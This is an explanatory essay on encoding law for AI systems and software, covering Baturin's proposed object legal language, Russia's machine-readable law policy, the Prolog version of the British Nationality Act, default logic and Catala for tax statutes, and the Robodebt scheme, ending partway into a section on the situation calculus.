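# Writing law for AI systems in a specialised formal language, and why legal judgements are hard to formalise

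## What is an object legal language, and what is it meant to do?

An object legal language is a reduced, formal version of legal language in which people state goals and legal limits to an AI system. It is part of a wider effort, usually called machine-readable law, to write legal rules in a form that software can apply directly. *Specialized Legal Language — Guided AI* (2023), by Yuri Baturin, a law professor at Moscow State University, gives the longest account of the idea. Baturin wants lawyers to help design AI systems and to give those systems the law in a language made for the purpose.

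The difficulty behind the proposal is that legislators write for people. A cyclist who reads that she must give way to pedestrians already knows what a pedestrian is, what giving way looks like, and roughly when a police officer would think she had failed to. A machine moving down the same street has only the information its designers and training supplied. Someone has to connect the words of the law to what the machine can detect and how it can move. Baturin counts this among the biggest problems in developing AI.

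An invented delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements can illustrate some basic terms. A *norm* is a single legal rule about what someone must, may or must not do, and under which conditions, such as "a delivery robot must not travel faster than 6 km/h on a pavement". An *algorithm*, in Baturin's definition, is a sequence of actions to achieve a purpose. For example, the robot could read its speed, compare it with 6, and brake if it is higher. A *formal language* is a set of symbols with strict rules for combining and interpreting them, as in the arithmetical statement "speed ≤ 6". An *encoding* is both the translation of a legal text into a formal language and the result, such as "if location = pavement, then speed ≤ 6".

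The speed norm sets a fixed limit, and lawyers call such a norm a *rule*, in a narrow sense of the word. A *standard*, such as "a delivery robot must take reasonable care not to obstruct pedestrians", leaves the judgement to whoever applies it, so the encoder has no number to write down. In *Machine-Readable Legal Documents*, Elena Berezina (2025) argues that formal logic alone cannot express legal principles or norms that contain evaluative terms such as "fairness" and "reasonableness". Even the speed limit requires some judgement, since somebody must decide whether a shop's forecourt counts as pavement, but they can record that decision in the map before the robot leaves the depot.

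### The proposal, step by step

In Baturin's account, a simple automatic device receives a goal together with an algorithm for reaching it. A more capable system would receive only the goal and work out the actions itself, so the goal has to be stated in a language the system can process, called the *object language*. Its developers define it in a fuller language, the *metalanguage*. In a Latin grammar written in English, for example, Latin is the object language and English is the metalanguage. Baturin argues that if lawyers are to share in the work, legal language has to serve as the metalanguage, so that legal concepts determine what the symbols of the object language stand for.

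He calls the result a "homomorphic image" of legal language. In mathematics a homomorphism is a mapping from one structure to another that respects the operations in each:

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) ∗ f(b)

Here ∘ combines two elements of the original structure and ∗ combines their images. Sorting whole numbers into "even" and "odd" is a simple example. It discards almost everything about each number, but addition still works, since any two odd numbers add up to an even one. Baturin wants the object language to simplify law in a similar way. It reproduces legal language only in part, keeping just enough of its structure and meanings to describe the complex operations that people prescribe to the system. The verb "can", for instance, would at first keep only one of its many legal meanings, being able to do something. In the robot's language, "pavement" might be only a label on a digital map, which would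 do no harm as long as every norm that mentions pavements still gave the result a lawyer would reach.

Baturin does not say which operations the mapping has to preserve, and until someone does, "homomorphic" is an analogy. The obvious candidate is inference, which would mean that whatever follows from the norms in prose should also follow from their encodings, at least for the cases the language covers. That test would be hard to meet because lawyers often disagree about what follows from the prose, and where they do, there is no single result for an encoding to match.

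The article's more everyday comparison, with a doctor's prescription, may be a better guide. A prescription is an algorithm for the pharmacist. Its input is substances and their proportions, and its result is a medicine. The patient understands only when and how often to take the medicine. The rest is in Latin-based jargon because the pharmacist has to carry it out exactly. In this comparison, an AI system would have the pharmacist's role.

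The object language expresses limits as well as goals. Baturin imagines a "normative block" inside the system, designed by lawyers, that would constrain the goals the system may adopt. Developers would load the norms while building the system. Besides traffic rules, he wants them to express in the object language the ethical principles from the Russian government's 2020 guidelines on regulating AI and robotics, which include the priority of human well-being and safety, a prohibition on harming people, human control, and compliance with the law. These principles, which he most wants to include, look the hardest to encode because most are very broad standards. A system can check "do not exceed 6 km/h" with a speedometer, but nobody has yet reduced human well-being to a measurement.

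He also asks whether the system should ever be free to break a norm. People can disobey and know that they can, and the law sometimes excuses a harm that prevents a greater one. He concludes that allowing this would probably be unwise at the outset.

Baturin also requires the system to formulate and describe its own goals in the same language, so that developers and users get feedback from it. The delivery robot might report that its goal is the door of number 14, that it is keeping to the limit of 6 km/h, and that its current sub-goal is to wait for a gap in the crowd. A lawyer who knows the language could read that report and object before anything happened. This check is only as good as the match between the goals the system reports and the ones that drive its behaviour. Baturin says little about how to establish that match, and he leaves introspection, meaning the system's ability to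 examine its own structure, outside the article's scope.

Creating an object legal language is much harder than using one. Baturin gives the job to a team of engineers, mathematicians, programmers and jurists, who would compile a joint dictionary of technical and legal terms. The finished language would combine legal and non-legal elements. Once it exists, setting a goal in it is "not hard to do", and a lawyer who has learned the language could manage it.

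### Silent and language-guided systems

Baturin distinguishes "strong AI" from "weak AI" by whether the system has a language. Writers on AI usually use "strong AI" to mean a system with a mind, or at least with abilities as general as a human's, and "weak AI" to mean a tool for a narrow task. The difference between his usage and theirs matters for everything he says about guidance.

He calls weak AI "silent" and gives the example of an autopilot. It exchanges symbols and messages with the pilot, but he does not count these as a language. When the pilot orders a change of direction, the order alters only the parameters of the existing goal or the path towards it. The device's goal is the one its makers gave it, and it cannot take on a new one or develop its own. Strictly speaking, he says, such an automaton has no intellect, and calling it "AI" is a concession to fashion.

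Strong AI, in Baturin's sense, is "language-guided". It contains software that processes statements in the object language, much as a compiler or interpreter translates or executes code. Anyone who knows the object language can give the AI a new goal, and the AI can also form its own goals and explain them in that language.

This definition is more about how a system communicates than how intelligent it is. A fairly old-fashioned planning program, which accepts a goal as a logical formula and searches for actions that would make the formula true, already meets part of it. The harder part is that the system must form its own goals and state them in terms people can inspect. A system could meet both parts and still be a poor judge of what the law requires.

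The definition also fits the article's main example awkwardly. The rules that Baturin examines most closely come from a Russian trial of driverless vehicles on the M-11 motorway, and he classes such vehicles as weak AI. He explains that no comparable rules exist for strong AI, so he treats the lawyer outside the vehicle as a model of the normative block that a future system would carry inside. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it means that the case for guiding a system by language rests on systems that, by his definition, have no language.

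Baturin argues for an object language because the fuller language people already use is ambiguous. People set themselves vague goals, in words with several meanings, and reach them in an unlimited number of ways. An object language is stricter, and he says it "forces AI to act with high certainty". He admits that ambiguity is useful among people, since it provokes the disputes that lead to social and scientific development. Some of those disputes are court cases over what a statute means. If the language leaves no room for them, whoever encodes the law has already decided some of the questions a judge would otherwise decide.

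### Two meanings of "object", and a family of languages

The article's English text sometimes calls the proposed language "object-based" and sometimes "object-oriented", as if the terms were interchangeable. The Russian abstract uses *ob"yektny*, which is closer to plain "object language". These terms cover two separate ideas.

Logicians call the language under discussion the object language, and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. The same language can be either. English is the metalanguage in a Latin grammar written in English, and the object language in a grammar of English written in French. "Object-oriented" has a different meaning in programming, where an object-oriented program consists of objects, which bundle data with the operations on those data. A "vehicle" object might hold a position and a speed, and have a "stop" operation.

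Baturin draws on both the logician's and the programmer's senses of "object". His account of goals, developers and metalanguage depends on the logician's sense. When he turns to building the language, he points to object-oriented programming languages, which he says arose because complex systems needed a natural way to describe the objects in them. The two senses are independent. A language for stating legal limits could consist only of logical formulas, with no programmer's objects, and still be an object language for the lawyers who define it. The proposal requires only the logician's sense, so "object legal language" is the better name, though a design that also groups the world into vehicles, roads and people may well be convenient.

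Baturin forecasts a family of object languages, one for each kind of use, and compares them to a *koine*, a common dialect that serves speakers of related tongues. What a language must contain depends on what the system is for, so a language for cars has little reason to include vocabulary for hospital robots. He cites the programmer D. Stepulyonok, who notes that a language with too few constructions makes many tasks long and clumsy to express, while one with too many is hard to implement. As each language grew, new terms could not contradict the definitions of earlier ones, a constraint similar to the rule in many programming languages that a name must be declared before it is used. Early choices would therefore bind later developers, including choices that turn out badly.

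A family of languages needs some way to keep its members consistent with one another. If a car's language defines "vehicle" differently from the language of the traffic system that directs it, each may comply with its own encoding of the law while the two together break it. Baturin's comparison with a koine suggests a common core but does not define one. The Russian government had proposed a remedy for the same problem two years earlier.

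### From Leibniz to Russia's machine-readable law

People have long hoped to put reasoning into an exact notation. Baturin mentions Ramon Llull, who tried in the thirteenth century to build a device for solving logical problems from his own system of concepts, and Descartes and Leibniz, who both proposed universal languages for classifying concepts. Leibniz hoped that the right symbols would let people settle questions by calculation.

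Soviet scholars pursued a version of this hope through *legal cybernetics*, which applied the science of control and communication to law. In 1970 the jurist V. N. Kudryavtsev published an essay on methods for classifying crimes, that is, for deciding which provision of the criminal code covers an act. Baturin quotes him as saying that nobody still disputed that the enforcement process could be programmed. This confidence was premature, and by Baturin's own account the achievements of that period "sunk into oblivion". He wants to recover them now that AI has given them a use.

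In 1988 the Soviet archive administration issued rules on machine-readable documents, which it defined as documents whose contents could be read automatically. Berezina (2024), in *The Experience of Implementing a Machine-Readable Format of Legal Documents in the Russian Federation*, notes that each document had to carry a code, a job title and the surname of the person responsible for its correctness. She would like a similar rule today for people who convert legal documents into machine-readable form, because their errors can cause harm for which no one is clearly answerable.

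The current Russian policy dates from 15 September 2021, when the Government Commission on Digital Development approved the *Concept for the Development of Machine-Readable Law Technologies* (2021). Experts at Skolkovo, the state-backed innovation centre near Moscow, had drafted it (Berezina, 2025). The *Concept* defines machine-readable law as a set of legal norms stated in a formal language on the basis of an *ontology*, together with the software that applies those norms. An ontology is a formal description of the things in a field and the relations between them, such as who can own, what counts as a sale, and which body supervises whom. One intended use is driverless transport, where norms could be built into systems that exchange data without human involvement.

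The commission is more definite than Baturin about the use of several languages. It lets developers use existing programming languages or invent a new one, but if there are several, all of them must work with one common legal ontology. "Vehicle" would then have the same meaning in every language. This also moves much of the difficulty into the ontology, because the people writing it would have to agree on one definition of a vehicle for every branch of law.

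In the commission's view, at the present level of technology, formal norms should supplement prose norms rather than replace them. Later, the formal text might come first, with the prose as a rendering of it. Both versions of a norm would take effect at the same time and have equal legal force. Among the risks the document lists are software that keeps executing a norm after the prose has changed, misclassification of events once fewer people are involved, and the difficulty of translating principles. Its safeguards include expert and public checks that the two versions correspond, a right for individuals to refuse automatic decisions that affect their rights, and a rule that the formal version has no priority over the prose. These provisions do not settle which version a court should follow when the two disagree, and a robot that relies on the formal version alone would already have acted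 by the time a court decided.

Berezina (2024) finds that, five years on, Russia has made most progress with documents through which people exercise rights or officials apply the law. The clearest example is the machine-readable power of attorney, a structured file that shows who may sign electronic documents for a company. The tax service's store held more than 535,000 of them in mid-January 2024 and about 937,000 by mid-May. The government was also testing a platform for drafting legislation, and a preliminary national standard for "smart" engineering standards took effect in February 2024 and runs until February 2027. None of these projects builds norms of conduct into moving machines.

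Even the power of attorney, one of the simplest legal documents, existed in two formats in 2024. Some platforms could not handle the newer one, and a company needed one file to send reports to the tax service and another to trade on electronic marketplaces. A family of languages for cars, drones and care robots would face the same problem with far more complicated content.

Berezina (2024) also doubts that "machine-readable law" is the right name. She argues that it is a new format for existing sources of law and must not replace the law itself. She considers the 2021 document insufficient without a legal strategy that includes plans, a method of translation and an account of which texts to leave untranslated. Academic discussion still covers much the same ground. In *Machine-Readable Law*, Andrey Perevozkin (2026) defines such law as law whose content information systems can recognise unambiguously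 because it uses formal languages, and he is still classifying the possible ways to create it.

Baturin's article describes elements that an object legal language would need, but he did not build the language, and the article contains no grammar and no norm in finished code. A brief search found no one who has built it since, and no published reply to the article. His proposal is best read as a research programme. It rests on four claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others. For example, they could accept that statutes have a conditional form and still doubt that a machine can follow them in a reduced language.

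1. Laws and programs share a structure. Baturin holds that a legal provision has the form "if, then, otherwise", which makes it a basic algorithm, and that legal and technical languages differ in vocabulary while they coincide in structure.
2. A reduced legal language can guide an AI system. The language must be small enough for a machine to process exactly and rich enough to carry the goals and limits that matter, and the system must be able to report its own goals in it.
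3. Lawyers must join the design. He would make the legal profession a mandatory party to the development of AI systems, on the ground that people who know the law have to help define the language in which a system receives it.
4. Legal judgements can be formalised if they are graded by context. Since few legal questions have the same definite answer everywhere, he proposes to give a judgement a range of meanings, or degrees of certainty, that vary with the context.

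## How far is a law like a computer program?

Programmers choose words that make a machine act, and lawyers choose words, in a statute or a deed, that change what people own or owe. The Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann (2022) concludes from this parallel, in *Programming Languages and Law*, that there is "a nearly exact analogy" between programs and legal texts.

Laws resemble programs in much more than Baturin's "if, then, otherwise". Statutes define terms and then use them elsewhere, as programs do with names. A cross-reference sends the reader to another section much as a function call sends the machine to another block of code. An amending act that replaces "six months" with "twelve months" in section 4 works like a software patch. Baturin makes his claim about legal provisions in general, but Grimmelmann expects encoding to work best in fields that use fixed rules rather than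 standards, where the people involved prize clarity and documents such as wills and licences keep repeating the same structures.

His formula also obscures a difference between legal norms and code. In Russian legal theory, "if, then, otherwise" traditionally stands for the conditions of a norm, the conduct it requires, and the sanction for a breach. In the "if, then, else" of many programming languages, the "else" branch runs when the condition is false, as in "if the delivery robot is on a pavement, keep to 6 km/h, else keep to 15". The legal "otherwise" applies when the condition is true and somebody disobeys, as in "if the robot is on a pavement, its operator must keep it to 6 km/h, otherwise the operator pays a fine". A working processor executes the instructions it is given, so ordinary code has no built-in way to represent a breach. An encoder who needs to represent one has to add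 it, usually with deontic operators, the formal symbols for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden".

Many provisions avoid this problem because they only define a status, such as citizenship, and contain no commands. Researchers chose a statute of this kind for the best-known test of the analogy.

### One clause of the British Nationality Act

In the summer of 1983, a group at Imperial College London began to translate the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose the Act partly because it was controversial and they hoped a formal version might clarify the dispute. It was also an easy case, because the Act was fairly self-contained and there was no case law yet to take into account.

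A basic Prolog rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions:

A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom on or after the day it came into force, 1 January 1983. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In compressed notation, the encoding runs roughly as follows:

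```
citizen_from(x, y, s1.1)   if   born_in_UK(x)
                           and  birth_date(x, y)
                           and  y ≥ 1 January 1983
                           and  qualifying_parent(x, y)

qualifying_parent(x, y)    if   parent(z, x) and citizen_on(z, y)
qualifying_parent(x, y)    if   parent(z, x) and settled_on(z, y)
```

Here x and z stand for any people and y for any date. Two separate rules with the same conclusion replace the statute's "or".

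Prolog works backwards from a question, much as a caseworker consulting the Act would. In an example from Sergot and colleagues, a user asks whether a boy called Peter is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The system finds a rule whose conclusion would answer the question, then turns each of the rule's conditions into a new question. It asks the user for Peter's date of birth (3 May 1983), his place of birth and his father's name. The father, William, was born in 1952, so his citizenship depends on a different part of the Act. The user confirms that on 31 December 1982 William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in the UK, and that Peter has neither renounced nor lost his citizenship. The system then reports that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1) and, on request, displays the rules it used.

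The encoding took several attempts. Section 1(3) gives some children a right to register if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2), so the program had to record which subsection had made a person a citizen. Section 50 makes a man the father only of his legitimate children, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry later. The program therefore had to record when someone became a parent, and the team had to alter every rule that mentioned a parent. The Act defines its terms, but sometimes dozens of sections after the rules that use them. Sergot and colleagues concede that such trial and error would be bad practice in programming, but they argue that formalising a statute is more like choosing the axioms of a theory, for which no rigorous method exists.

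By the end of that August one student, Fariba Sadri, had translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages with no expert legal help. A demonstration version with about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. They tested the program on a limited number of real and invented people and never meant it for official use. The project showed that a large piece of real legislation could be turned into a program that kept much of the law's structure and gave reasons for its answers.

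The program contained some material that was not in the Act. Parliament had not specified when a child becomes a citizen under section 1, so the team assumed the moment of birth or, for an abandoned baby, the day somebody found it. Vague conditions such as "good character" stayed undefined, and the program could return a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the Act left a matter to the Secretary of State, the team added a condition that the Secretary of State had so decided. These are sensible ways to keep judgement out of the code, but a person still has to make the judgement. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by a European research project on computational law, notes that only courts and tribunals can settle such concepts with authority. A user asked whether Peter is of good character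 may answer differently from a judge.

### The abandoned baby

Section 1(2) caused the most trouble. It covers a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless the contrary is shown, the law treats the baby as born there to a parent who qualifies.

Prolog handles "not" through *negation as failure*, which treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to show Q fails. This suits exceptions, since it is natural to assume that an exception does not apply if nobody can show that it does. Negation as failure depends on the *closed-world assumption* that anything the system cannot show to be true is false.

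The encoding of section 1(2) needed two negatives, because the baby is a citizen if nobody can show that it was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose both negatives mean failure to prove, and nobody knows who the parents are. The search for a qualifying parent fails, so the program treats "not born to a qualifying parent" as shown and refuses citizenship to the child the clause is meant to protect. Classical logic doesn't solve the problem, because the two negatives cancel out and somebody would have to prove that a parent qualifies.

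Sergot and colleagues rewrote the inner condition so that the program had to identify both parents and establish that neither qualified. They left the hardest questions about the parents to the user and described the result as not entirely satisfactory. The exercise also exposed an apparent gap in the Act, which seems to make no provision for cases where the parents turn up years later and neither qualifies, removing the reason for treating the child as a citizen.

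Any lawyer would therefore understand the phrase "unless the contrary is shown", but the obvious translation reversed its meaning. The team noticed in this case because everyone agreed on what the clause was for.

### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who moved from computer science to the law school at Queen's University Belfast, argued in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986) that the Imperial College team had a muddled view of the legal process and of what logic programming could add to it. He restated the case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), after the boom in such systems had ended. His main point is that law is "agonistic", meaning that legal positions develop through conflict with other positions. Someone encoding a law looks for a core meaning that everyone accepts, but a barrister is paid to find another reading. Leith asks readers to imagine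 two litigants in court, each waving a printout to show the judge that the computer has found in their favour.

He supports this with interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers. The barristers valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules, and one said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Another reported that in licensing law, previous cases had defined every word of the statute.

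These interviews are good evidence about disputes that reach a barrister but weaker evidence about law as a whole, because people seldom hire barristers over uncontested points. Peter's citizenship, for example, follows from two dates, a place and his father's status, and it is hard to see how anyone would contest it. Sergot and colleagues had also said that they wanted only to apply written rules to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning.

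Others, and sometimes members of the group, promised more. Leith quotes Marek Sergot writing in 1982 that the law in logical form could "function as a program which interprets the law". But the group had interpreted the Nationality Act themselves, and their program worked out the consequences of that interpretation. Leith also cites Robert Kowalski, the group's leading figure, conceding in 2001 that logic programming had failed to live up to some of its most ambitious promises. Kowalski was referring to its failure to replace ordinary programming languages, so the remark does not settle anything about statutes.

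### Exceptions to exceptions

Even when nobody disputes a law's meaning, "if, then, otherwise" is a poor fit for the way legislators arrange rules. They tend to put a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, sometimes in a different statute passed years later. In section 11 of the Nationality Act, for example, subsection (2) removes part of what subsection (1) grants. Sergot and colleagues handled this by adding a condition to the general rule, "and not prevented by 11(2)". This works, but the encoder must edit the general rule for each new exception, even though the rule's own wording in the statute has not changed. In a chain of "if" and "else", the encoder must instead test the narrowest exception first and the general rule last, which is often the reverse of the statute's order. The answers may be right, but a lawyer can no longer check the code against the statute side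 by side.

Section 163 of the US Internal Revenue Code is a short example. Taxpayers may generally deduct interest on a debt, but individuals may not deduct personal interest. Interest on a qualifying home loan does not count as personal interest, so it is deductible within limits.

Classical logic handles this awkwardly because it is *monotonic*. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Γ, it still follows when somebody adds another premise ψ:

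if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ

Someone who knows only that Ann paid interest may conclude that she can deduct it, but they should withdraw that conclusion if they learn that the interest was on credit card debt from a holiday. A rule is *defeasible* if an exception or a stronger rule can override it in this way. Negation as failure had already made the Imperial College program's logic non-monotonic, but the encoder still had to write out by hand which rule overrides which.

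Sarah Lawsky, a tax scholar at the University of Illinois, argues that at least some reasoning with statutes is defeasible in its basic structure. Lawsky (2018), in *A Logic for Statutes*, proposes to model it with *default logic*. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced this logic in 1980, with rules of the form

α : β / γ

This means that if α holds, and nothing known rules out β, one may conclude γ. The clause on abandoned babies fits the pattern well. Let α be "somebody found this newborn abandoned in the United Kingdom", and let β and γ both be "this child was born in the United Kingdom to a qualifying parent".

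In Lawsky's account, as a review in the online journal Jotwell explains, the tax code contains two orders of rules. Default rules have the familiar "if, then" form, and priority rules rank them. A simplified version of section 163 would be:

```
d1:  interest                  →  deductible
d2:  personal interest         →  not deductible
d3:  interest on a home loan   →  deductible

priority:  d1 < d2 < d3
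```

Ann's credit-card interest triggers d1 and d2, and d2 wins because it ranks higher. Her mortgage interest also triggers d3, which outranks the other two. Interest on a loan for her business triggers only d1. If Congress creates another exception, the encoder adds a fourth rule with its rank and leaves the first three unchanged. The logic does not define "personal". Lawsky describes reasoning that starts after someone has resolved the ambiguities and fixed the meaning of the terms.

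### Catala and the tax codes

Catala is a programming language that has defaults and exceptions built in. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented it in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). Its core, as Grimmelmann puts it, is the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of computation, with a single addition for exceptions. The added expression looks like this:

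⟨ exceptions | condition :- result ⟩

The computer evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one of them applies, its value is the answer. If none applies, the computer checks the condition, and returns the result if the condition is true or an "empty" value if it is false. If two exceptions apply at once and neither ranks above the other, the program stops and reports a conflict. An exception can have exceptions of its own, so the three rules on interest nest inside one another:

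⟨ ⟨ ⟨ home loan :- yes ⟩ | personal :- no ⟩ | interest :- yes ⟩

Catala lets a programmer put each exception next to the passage of the statute that creates it and name the rule it qualifies, so lawyers can check the code a paragraph at a time. The compiler then nests the exceptions.

Merigoux and his co-authors tried the language on the rules for French family benefits and found a bug in the state's official implementation. This supports the analogy because it shows that a close encoding can independently check the software an administration already runs. That software is often the only version of a rule that most claimants see.

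The French income tax shows why an administration might want such a check. The tax authority has to calculate each taxpayer's tax from a code of about 3,500 pages. In 2022 Grimmelmann described a system that still relied on M, a custom language from 1990 that had become fragile and hard to maintain. Researchers working with the authority had reverse-engineered M, given it a precise mathematical meaning, and designed a cleaner successor, M++, with a compiler that handles both. They were using these tools to audit the tax computation and hoped eventually to prove parts of it correct.

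Tax law suits this work well. A second Jotwell review, of Lawsky's article *Coding the Code*, points out that most of tax law comes down to a specific amount due, and that it attaches consequences to what people have already done instead of telling them what to do. A robot on a pavement needs rules that tell it what to do, so success with tax does not show that the same methods would guide a machine.

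Lawsky's latest work looks at what happens when a statute contradicts itself. In classical logic, a contradiction makes a set of rules useless, because any statement follows from P and not-P together. Lawyers can work with contradictory statutes because they have conventions for resolving the contradictions. A later statute prevails over an earlier one, and a specific provision over a general one. A duty to pay $10 can also coexist with a duty to pay $20 if the first sets only a minimum.

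These conventions sometimes fail. In *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, Lawsky (2026) uses an automated theorem prover to help show that one tax statute, section 121, requires inconsistent outcomes on the same facts. Marks (2026), reviewing the article in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, explains that the statute exempts part of the profit when people sell their main home. The exemption is limited to $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple who both meet the conditions. If the spouses do not both meet the conditions, the limit is the sum of what each could have claimed alone. A separate subsection scales the limit down for people who have to sell early for certain reasons, but it is unclear which limit it scales.

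Suppose a couple sell because of a new job when one has lived in the house for the required two years and the other for only one. If the reduction applies to each spouse separately, they may exempt $250,000 plus half of $250,000, for a total of $375,000. If it applies to the joint limit, and the shorter stay sets the fraction, they may exempt half of $500,000, or $250,000. The usual conventions don't settle which reading is right, because Congress enacted the whole section at once and at the same level of detail.

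The Treasury and the tax service have chosen the separate calculation in their publications and worksheets, so an encoder can follow them. Lawsky is more concerned about cases where no official body has chosen. Ordinary code has to return something, so the programmer would be deciding a point of law without authority. She argues that Congress, the courts and the agencies should resolve inconsistencies, and that code should implement the law only as they have resolved it. Catala helps because it can expose a conflict that a programmer using another language might settle without noticing.

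### Does a program mean whatever it does?

A program does whatever its instructions make the machine do, while courts and other authorised people decide what a law means, usually after hearing argument. In *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, Grimmelmann (2023) thinks it is too simple to say that a program's meaning is just its effects, a view he calls "naive functional meaning". The view is attractive because it would settle every dispute by experiment, since anyone can run the program and watch.

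The flaw in the naive view is that programs have bugs. Suppose a bank's cash machine pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down a certain six buttons. On the naive view, people who go from machine to machine doing this are entitled to the money because the software allows it. Grimmelmann summarises this position as "bug is law". Few judges would accept it, and in a case with similar facts, *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the High Court of Australia upheld a conviction for theft.

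Grimmelmann therefore distinguishes the naive meaning from two others. The *literal functional meaning* of a program is what it would do on a computer that worked properly, so a stray cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory does not change it. The *ordinary functional meaning* is what the program would do if it were also free of bugs. People rely on the conventions of a technical community to decide what counts as working properly and what counts as a bug, so he concludes that the meaning of software is "inescapably social".

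This makes programs more like statutes than most programmers would expect. A formal language removes ambiguity about what the machine will do next, which is only part of what Baturin hopes for. People can still disagree about whether the machine should have done it, and to answer them someone must look outside the code, at a specification or at what its programmers were trying to achieve.

Code and law still differ in timing. A cash machine pays out first, and any legal argument comes afterwards. Laurence Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, treats this as the central difference between the two kinds of rule. Self-executing code takes effect without anyone having to interpret it first, whereas a legal rule in prose takes effect through people who read it in context and can dispute what it requires. Diver calls the practice that makes room for such disputes *legality*,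 and contrasts it with *legalism*, in which rules are just commands to obey. Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal scholar who led the COHUBICOL project for which Diver was writing, made the related argument in *Code-driven Law* (2020) that code freezes the future, in the sense that whoever writes it has to decide in advance how a norm will apply to situations that have not yet arisen.

Officials who apply prose law also often act first. A tax office sends out demands and a council tows cars, and the people affected appeal later, if they can afford to. But an official about to tow a car can notice a hospital badge on the windscreen and stop, while a program will stop only if someone wrote in an exception for hospital badges. Diver thinks some forms of encoding could improve legal protection. The risk grows with the amount of discretion the software replaces, so it is near its highest for a robot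 that receives its norms in executable form.

### Whose reading is the encoding?

If an encoding always contains somebody's interpretation, its authority depends on whose interpretation it is. Private companies write many encodings. For example, a company that sells tax software or builds delivery robots turns its own reading of the law into code. Its customers may treat the output as the law, but a court does not have to defer to it. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose results people take as legally accurate even when they are not.

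An administration's own encoding carries more weight. It is still only an interpretation, which a court can reject, but it may go unexamined for years. The worksheet method for section 121 usually favours taxpayers, and Marks observes that the American rules on who may sue therefore limit challenges to it. In this way, an administrative choice can become the law applied in practice on a point that Congress left contradictory.

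At the far end of Diver's range, a legislature enacts the code itself and machines enforce it. The Russian government's 2021 concept comes close to this by proposing equal legal force for the formal and prose versions of a norm. Someone could then argue that a bug in the formal version is law, which they could not argue about a bug in a cash machine. A court could still correct the bug by looking to the legislature's purpose, as courts do with misprints in statutes, but it could no longer say that the prose is the law and the code is a faulty copy.

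Amendments cause problems under each arrangement. Once their encoding had hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found that it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a small change was easy or required major restructuring. It usually depended on whether they had happened to pick a convenient concept at the start. Marks expects similar trouble with Catala, since an amendment to one section has to fit into code that already represents the rest. When the encodings are private, every supplier has to notice the amendment and update its own code. Until a supplier does, its machines can break the new law even if they follow their code exactly.

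Several people have proposed encoding a law before it passes to reduce these problems. Any contradiction found in the bill can then go back to the people with the authority to remove it. Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Nationality Act saw this use for the Imperial College program when the team demonstrated it in January 1984. In *Towards Formalizing Statute Law as Default Logic through Automatic Semantic Parsing*, Pertierra, Lawsky and colleagues envisage software that would translate the existing tax code into logic, so that drafters could extend and check the logical version before turning it into prose. Marks recommends Catala to legislative drafters for much the same reason.

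### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on an official encoding that had no basis in law. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used the scheme to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The law set a person's entitlement for each fortnight according to what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme divided the person's annual income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the year, and treated the average as what they had earned in each one unless they could show otherwise.

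The Australian tax year runs from July to June. Suppose a student earns nothing from July to December, while she receives benefits, and then earns A$26,000 from a new job by the end of June. Averaging spreads this over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The scheme would compare that figure with the zero income she had truthfully reported while on benefits, and claim she owed back money she had been entitled to receive. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from years before.

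When the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. By then the government had collected roughly A$750 million of that money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not comply with the legislation.

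The software's arithmetic was correct. In Grimmelmann's terms, the program had no bug, at least by the standards of the people who ordered it, and trying to prove that the code met its specification would have revealed no error. Officials could have made the same mistake with a calculator, but automation let them repeat it on a scale no office of caseworkers could have matched. It also left each recipient to discover and contest the error alone.

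Robodebt's rule has the same logical form as the clause on abandoned babies. Under both, an official must presume a fact unless somebody shows the contrary, and Catala could express either in a few lines. Parliament enacted the presumption about the babies, but nobody with the power to do so had enacted the one about income. Baturin is right that a programming language can reproduce the structure of many legal provisions, and the work on nationality, tax and benefits shows that doing so can expose gaps and errors. But that structure cannot show whether an encoding means what the law means, or whether the encoded rule has any basis in law.

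## What would the language have to contain?

Baturin's sketch of an object legal language begins with words for describing the world and acting in it: "situation", "fact", "action", "result", "cause", "can", "knowledge" and "strategy". Much of this vocabulary comes from a founding paper of AI research. Two computer scientists at Stanford, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action would achieve its goal. Their notation became known as the *situation calculus*, and it gives Baturin's terms fairly exact meanings:

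- A situation, s, is the complete state of the world at one instant. Nobody can describe it in full, so a program works with facts about it.
- A fact is a statement that is true in a situation, such as at(car, depot, s).
- An action is something the system does, such as turning right. The expression result(turn-right, s) stands for the situation that follows if it turns right in s. The original notation also names whoever acts, which is unnecessary when there is only one car.
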